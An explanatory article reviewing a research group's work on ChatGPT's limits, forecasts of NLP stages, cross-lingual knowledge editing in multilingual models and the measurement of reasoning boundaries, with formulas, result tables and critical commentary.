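The test results in chapter 6 are more mixed. ChatGPT correctly calculated (175 × 45 + 15) / 5 as 1,578, while YouChat answered 584 and Perplexity 787.5. But ChatGPT failed on a question from a civil service exam. An organisation assigns 65 graduates to 7 departments, and the administrative department gets more than any other. What is the smallest number it can get? The answer is 11, because if it got 10, the other six could get at most 9 each, for a total of 64. ChatGPT compared the administrative department with all the others combined and answered 33. Perplexity answered correctly, but Sui and Gao note that the solution was available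 online.

As a remedy, Che and Ming Liu point to models that use outside programs. For example, Meta's Toolformer writes requests to a calculator, and other systems write a short program and have a computer run it.

The limitation did not last. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The remedy is still relevant, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

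### From text to the physical world

Chapter 7 ends with general AI. It repeats the predictions of greater scale and "homogenization" that Che and Ting Liu had made in 2022, before ChatGPT, and connects them to the "World Scopes" of Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who sort the sources from which a machine can learn language into five levels:

| World Scope | What the system learns from | Where chapter 7 places current technology |
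|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small collections of text | Early NLP |
| 2 | Text from the internet | Pretrained language models |
| 3 | Sound and images | Still needed |
| 4 | Action in the physical world | Still needed |
| 5 | Interaction with human society | ChatGPT, through conversation |

People learn words partly by connecting them to things they see, hear and touch. Che and Ming Liu argue that a machine has to do something similar before it can truly understand concepts. In their view, ChatGPT jumped from level 2 straight to level 5 because it talks with its users.

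That is generous to ChatGPT. A child who is corrected usually remembers the correction the next day, but according to Chapter 1, ChatGPT could not take in new knowledge in real time, so a conversation had no lasting effect on it unless OpenAI later used that conversation for training.

The tone also became more confident between the two texts. In 2022, Che and Ting Liu wrote that learning from images, physical action and social interaction would pave the way for general AI. A year later, Che and Ming Liu had "every reason to believe" that it would arrive in the near future, once ChatGPT could handle images and sound and had a body. They do not explain why these additions would be enough.

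### A new stage every few years

Chapter 1 contains a more precise forecast, which Che and colleagues called bold. They noticed that each stage in the history of NLP had lasted about half as long as the one before: 40 years, 20, about 10, then 5. If the pattern continued, ChatGPT's stage would last two or three years and something new would replace it around 2025.

The dates in their own diagram fit less neatly:

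| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale expert knowledge | 1950–1990 | 40 |
| Shallow machine learning | 1990–2010 | 20 |
| Deep learning | 2010–2017 | 7 |
| Pretrained language models | 2018–2023 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 2023–? | 2 to 3 (forecast) |

Deep learning lasted 7 years here, about a third as long as the stage before it, and the next stage lasted 5 years, about 70% as long as deep learning. Applying those two ratios to the 5-year stage gives a range of 1.8 to 3.6 years for ChatGPT, which would put the next change between late 2024 and the second half of 2026. Halving is still correct on average, since the stages shrank from 40 years to 5 in three steps.

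Strict halving cannot go on for long, however. If the ChatGPT stage lasts 2.5 years, then all the stages from 2023 onwards add up to

$$2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + \dots = \frac{2.5}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 5 \text{ years}$$

and NLP would go through infinitely many stages by 2028.

Even so, the date was a good guess. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In the February lecture, according to Harbin Institute of Technology, Che singled out DeepSeek's success in training a model to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Strictly, that describes R1-Zero, a sister model, because R1 itself was also trained on some worked examples. He advised the audience to write clear instructions, provide reference material, break hard problems into parts and give the model time to think.

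Whether reasoning models are a new stage depends on how one defines a stage. They are pretrained language models with further training, and people still use them by asking questions in ordinary language. But ChatGPT was also a pretrained model with further training, and the Harbin report counted it as a separate stage, so by that standard reasoning models should count as one too. Rogers would count fewer stages. She told Quanta that the underlying idea, learning from a large amount of text in the hope that it helps with something else, had not changed since the word vectors of 2013.

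## What has his group found about correcting language models and the limits of their reasoning?

Che and three co-authors found that correcting a fact in English does little to correct a model's answers in other languages unless the correction method has been trained on translations. Che has also worked on getting models to reason better in languages other than English, and on how hard a problem can get before step-by-step reasoning fails. Other researchers are listed first on all these papers, and Che is listed last on most of them, which in this field often indicates the senior researcher.

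### One correction, many languages

A language model can get a fact wrong, as ChatGPT did with Lu Xun, or its facts can go out of date. Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana in 2022, so a model trained on earlier text will probably give the old name. Retraining the whole model to fix one name would be far too expensive, so model editing changes the parameters just enough to replace the answer.

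Earlier research on editing had dealt with only a single language. In *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2023), with Che as the third of four authors, studied editing in multilingual models. They posted a first version in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, so the work concerns the multilingual pretrained models of that time, not chatbots.

They require the editor to carry a correction into every language without changing unrelated answers. If someone corrects the capital of Kazakhstan in English, the model should give the new answer in Chinese, Swahili and every other language it handles, but it should still name Tashkent as the capital of Uzbekistan in all of them. These requirements are hard to meet together because a change strong enough to reach every language can easily damage other facts.

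The obvious way to make a correction is to fine-tune the model on it. The training algorithm works out a gradient, which shows how each parameter should move to make the new answer more likely. Following the gradient directly tends to disturb other answers. MEND, one of the editors that Xu and colleagues adapted, adds a small network that turns the gradient into a more selective change. This extra network first has to practise on many sample corrections, and its training lowers two losses. In the usual notation for such editors:

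$$L = -c \log p_{\theta'}(y \mid x_j) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid u)\right)$$

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the edited one, y is the corrected answer, x_j is the question in language j, and u is an unrelated question. The first loss is small when the edited model gives the corrected answer. The second measures how much the edit shifts the model's probabilities on the unrelated question. The constant c sets the balance between the two losses.

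In a single-language editor, the correction and all the questions are in the same language. Xu and colleagues instead drew the languages at random during training from a parallel corpus, which has the same sentences in several languages. The editor might receive a correction in English and have to apply it to a question in Thai. With 53 languages, there are 2,809 possible pairs of edit language and question language. Training on every pair for every fact would be slow, but random draws cover many of them over a long training run.

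Their other idea gave the paper its title. "Anisotropic" means differing by direction, and here it means treating each language differently. Xu and colleagues gave each language its own mask m, an array of numbers that amplifies some of the model's weights W:

$$W + m \odot W$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight of 0.4 with a mask entry of 0.5 becomes 0.6, and a weight with a mask entry of 0 does not change. The masks therefore let an edit emphasize different subsets of parameters for different languages.

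### What the translations did

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. mLAMA contains simple facts in 53 languages, each with a blank for the model to fill. XNLI contains pairs of sentences in 15 languages, and the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

They scored the results on accuracy, the share of questions that get the corrected answer, and consistency, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. The success score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low, so an editor that changes nothing gets a success score of zero despite its perfect consistency.

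For English edits on mLAMA, a MEND editor trained only in English had an accuracy of 24.76 and a consistency of 61.09:

$$\frac{2 \times 24.76 \times 61.09}{24.76 + 61.09} = 35.24$$

About three quarters of the corrections did not take effect, and the editor changed nearly four in ten unrelated answers. When Xu and colleagues trained the editor on all the languages, the success rate for corrections rose to 86.05%.

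The masks, which are the idea in the paper's title, added much less than training on parallel data in all the languages. In a harder test, where the edits themselves could be in any language, the masks raised success from 78.92 to 80.47, a gain of about 1.5 points. Training on all the languages had added almost 51.

This is also the method's main weakness, since many languages have little parallel data. The experiments tested single edits, whereas a model in real use would need a steady stream of them. The new answer also stays in the language of the edit, so correcting the capital in English teaches the model to answer "Astana" even to a Chinese question, where the reader would expect 阿斯塔纳. The method could also be misused to spread false information across all 53 languages.

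### Larger models have the same problem

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that a correction made in one language mostly doesn't carry over to others without special training, even though today's models are far larger and much better at languages than earlier ones. The benchmark *MLaKE* (2025) shows better transfer within a language family than between families. *Editing Across Languages* (2025), a survey by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, still lists language anisotropy among the open problems.

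Most of the newer tests use methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. These treat a layer of the model as a memory in which a question triggers a stored answer, and they calculate a change to that layer directly. Unlike the Harbin editor, they are not trained on translations. The table shows scores for edits made in English and then tested in English and in Chinese. Each study uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

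| Study | Model | Method | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* | Llama 2, 7B | ROME | 96.09 | 49.94 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | X-KDE | 99.93 | 94.81 |
| Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench* | Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT | 75.47 | 44.42 |
| Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* | Llama 3.1, 8B | AlphaEdit | 96.99 | 57.86 |

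X-KDE is the exception, and the only method here that trains on parallel text. Wu and colleagues fine-tune the model once, on English corrections paired with Chinese questions and answers, so that it learns to apply a correction given in another language. They then train it to prefer answers in the language of the question, which deals with the "Astana" problem. Unlike the Harbin editor, X-KDE keeps later corrections in an outside store instead of writing each one into the parameters, but it supports the same conclusion about translations.

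The scores around 50 make transfer look better than it was, because Wu and colleagues' measure gives partial credit for overlapping words. In CLM-Bench, a third method, PMET, scored about 43 in Chinese whether the edits were in Chinese, English or both, which suggests that 44 is close to what a model scores when an edit has no effect.

Hu and colleagues wrote their 1,010 test facts in Chinese first, because benchmarks translated from English contain few names that matter to Chinese readers. They found that Chinese and English edits changed the model in directions nearly at right angles to each other. When they made every edit in both languages, the model did about as well in each as it had when edited in that language alone. Repeating each edit in every language is therefore workable for two languages, but it would be tedious for 53.

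Verma and colleagues looked into why the English edits fail. Call the change that an English edit makes r₁, and the change that the other language needs r₂. They split the distance between what the other language needs and what it gets into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{gap}^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

α is the share of the English change that a question in the other language triggers, γ is the share it ought to trigger, and r₂^⊥ is the part of r₂ at right angles to r₁, which no English edit can supply. For Chinese, with ROME, the average values give (0.297 − 0.086)² + 0.966², or about 0.98. With no transfer at all (α = 0) the figure would be 1.02, so the English edit hardly closed the gap.

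They then trained the model on parallel facts to bring its internal representations of the languages closer together. In Chinese, α rose to 0.579, but the orthogonal component stayed at 0.960, and the share of successful edits rose only from 33.59% to 39.51%. In German, the share of successful edits fell from 72.62% to 61.17%.

This fits the Harbin group's suspicion that languages need different changes, but it does not show that masks are the way to make those changes. Verma and colleagues studied only methods that calculate an edit from one language, so their result does not rule out a trained editor like MEND. There is also some evidence that corrections can transfer between languages without the kind of training X-KDE uses. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) describes an editor, LangEdit, whose corrections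 also took effect in some languages not used in the edits.

Verma and colleagues point out that a correction that stops a harmful answer in English may fail in another language, so developers should test it in every language their model supports.

### Reasoning across languages

Users of a commercial chatbot cannot edit its parameters, but they can change the prompt. In *Cross-lingual Prompting*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt to help models answer questions in languages other than English, the language that dominated OpenAI's training instructions. Che is the last of five authors, all marked as equal contributors.

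Their method uses two prompts. The first gives the model a question in a language such as Swahili and instructs it to understand the task in English, step by step. The second instructs it to solve the task, again step by step. In one example, the model overlooked that a character called Jessie was 20 years old when given an ordinary prompt. It did not miss this fact when it first went through the question sentence by sentence. Putting both instructions into a single prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 10.4 points.

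The group then repeated the procedure with several languages in the place of English and let the answers vote. The table shows GPT-3.5's average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in ten languages:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 48.6 |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 51.0 |
| Reasoning in English | 57.8 |
| Translating the question into English with Google first | 68.4 |
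| Cross-lingual prompting | 70.6 |
| Cross-lingual prompting with a vote across languages | 76.7 |

The vote across languages is the more convincing result. It beat an ordinary vote among several answers in one language by about 4.5 points, so the variety of languages seems to help in itself. Without the vote, the lead over Google's translation is only 2.2 points, and Qin and colleagues found that rewording the first prompt could shift the results by more than 4 points. In Telugu, the model's weakest language, translation still scored higher than the vote, at 58.0% against 52.0%. Adding languages to the vote improved the result when they were common on the web, but rarer ones made it worse.

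Che is also the eighth of nine authors on *Multilingual Large Language Model* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts research on multilingual models by how each method aligns the languages. "Alignment" here means getting a model to treat equivalent sentences in different languages alike, and does not refer to human values.

### How hard a problem can get

The 2023 Harbin report attributed ChatGPT's trouble with arithmetic and logic to a natural limitation of such models. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that limit in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*. Che is the last of the paper's five authors and one of its two corresponding authors.

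Their central concept is the reasoning boundary, the greatest difficulty d at which a model m still reaches a chosen accuracy K on a task t:

$$B_{K}(t \mid m) = \sup\{d : \mathrm{Acc}(t \mid d, m) = K\}$$

Difficulty can be measured by the size of the numbers or the number of steps. Two boundaries, at 90% and 10% accuracy, divide problems into three zones. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, was more than 90% accurate at multiplication when the product was at most 220,000, and less than 10% accurate when it was above 2 million. In the easy zone, the model was reliable even without worked examples in the prompt. In the middle zone, it got some problems right, and voting among several attempts helped, but voting made no difference in the hard zone.

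A word problem takes both planning and calculation, so Chen and colleagues proposed a law for combining the two boundaries:

$$B(c,p) = \frac{1}{\dfrac{N_1}{B(c) - b_1} + \dfrac{N_2}{B(p) - b_2}}$$

B(c) is the boundary for calculation, and B(p) is the boundary for planning. The constants N and b put them on a common scale. If calculation is 6 and planning is 3 on that scale, the combined boundary is 1/(1/6 + 1/3) = 2, which is lower than either. With a perfect calculator, the first term disappears and the boundary rises to 3, the limit set by planning alone.

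This offers an explanation for why outside tools help. On BigGSM, a set of harder problems the group built, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 57.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 71.6% with tools. It reached 78.3% when the model wrote its whole plan as a program, which the group attributes to code being a clearer way to plan. They also designed a prompt to make the model do as much in each step as it safely can, and so use fewer steps. Combining this prompt with the program method raised accuracy to 80.6%.

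The group tested the framework on 27 models and five tasks, including arithmetic, mathematical word problems and questions that require combining several facts. They report that the law fits very well, though its constants give it some flexibility to fit the data. They also claim that models are aware of their own boundaries, but the evidence for this is weaker. Over 65% of the problems a model made up fell in its own easy zone, but a model might write easy problems because most problems in its training text are easy.

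### Longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 soon pushed these boundaries much further. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey with Che as the last of ten authors, describes how such models reason differently. A short chain of thought moves through a few steps in order and never returns to an earlier one. A long chain allows many more steps, explores several possible routes, and goes back to check and correct earlier steps. The survey stresses that these abilities developed separately in earlier systems before o1 and R1 combined them.

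The group extended its framework in Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), *RBF++*, with Che last of seven authors. They tested 38 models on 13 tasks, some involving images, and again found that the boundaries combined as predicted. The general law changed slightly in this version, which no longer divides the result by n − 1, where n is the number of abilities, as the 2024 version did. This makes no difference for two abilities, but for three the old formula gives half the value of the new one unless the constants offset the difference.

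RBF++ is also unclear about what the newer training achieved. It says in its introduction that reinforcement learning moved the 10% boundary about a hundredfold and barely affected the 90% one. In a later section, it says the same kind of training had an especially strong effect on the 90% boundary, as the 2024 paper had said of o1. The difference matters to users because moving the 90% boundary makes more problems safe to hand over, rather than bringing occasional success on very hard ones, as moving the 10% boundary does.

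The long chain-of-thought survey cites several independent studies that also found that accuracy falls once problems pass a certain complexity. One of them, GSM-Infinite, links different limits to different levels of accuracy. These studies support the idea of a boundary, but as the survey describes them, they do not test the law for combining boundaries.

The survey also uses the framework to explain "overthinking", in which longer reasoning improves answers up to a point and then makes them worse. On this account, a chain of reasoning that grows too long crosses the model's boundary. But Chen and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant link between reasoning length and accuracy, so it is not settled how general the effect is.
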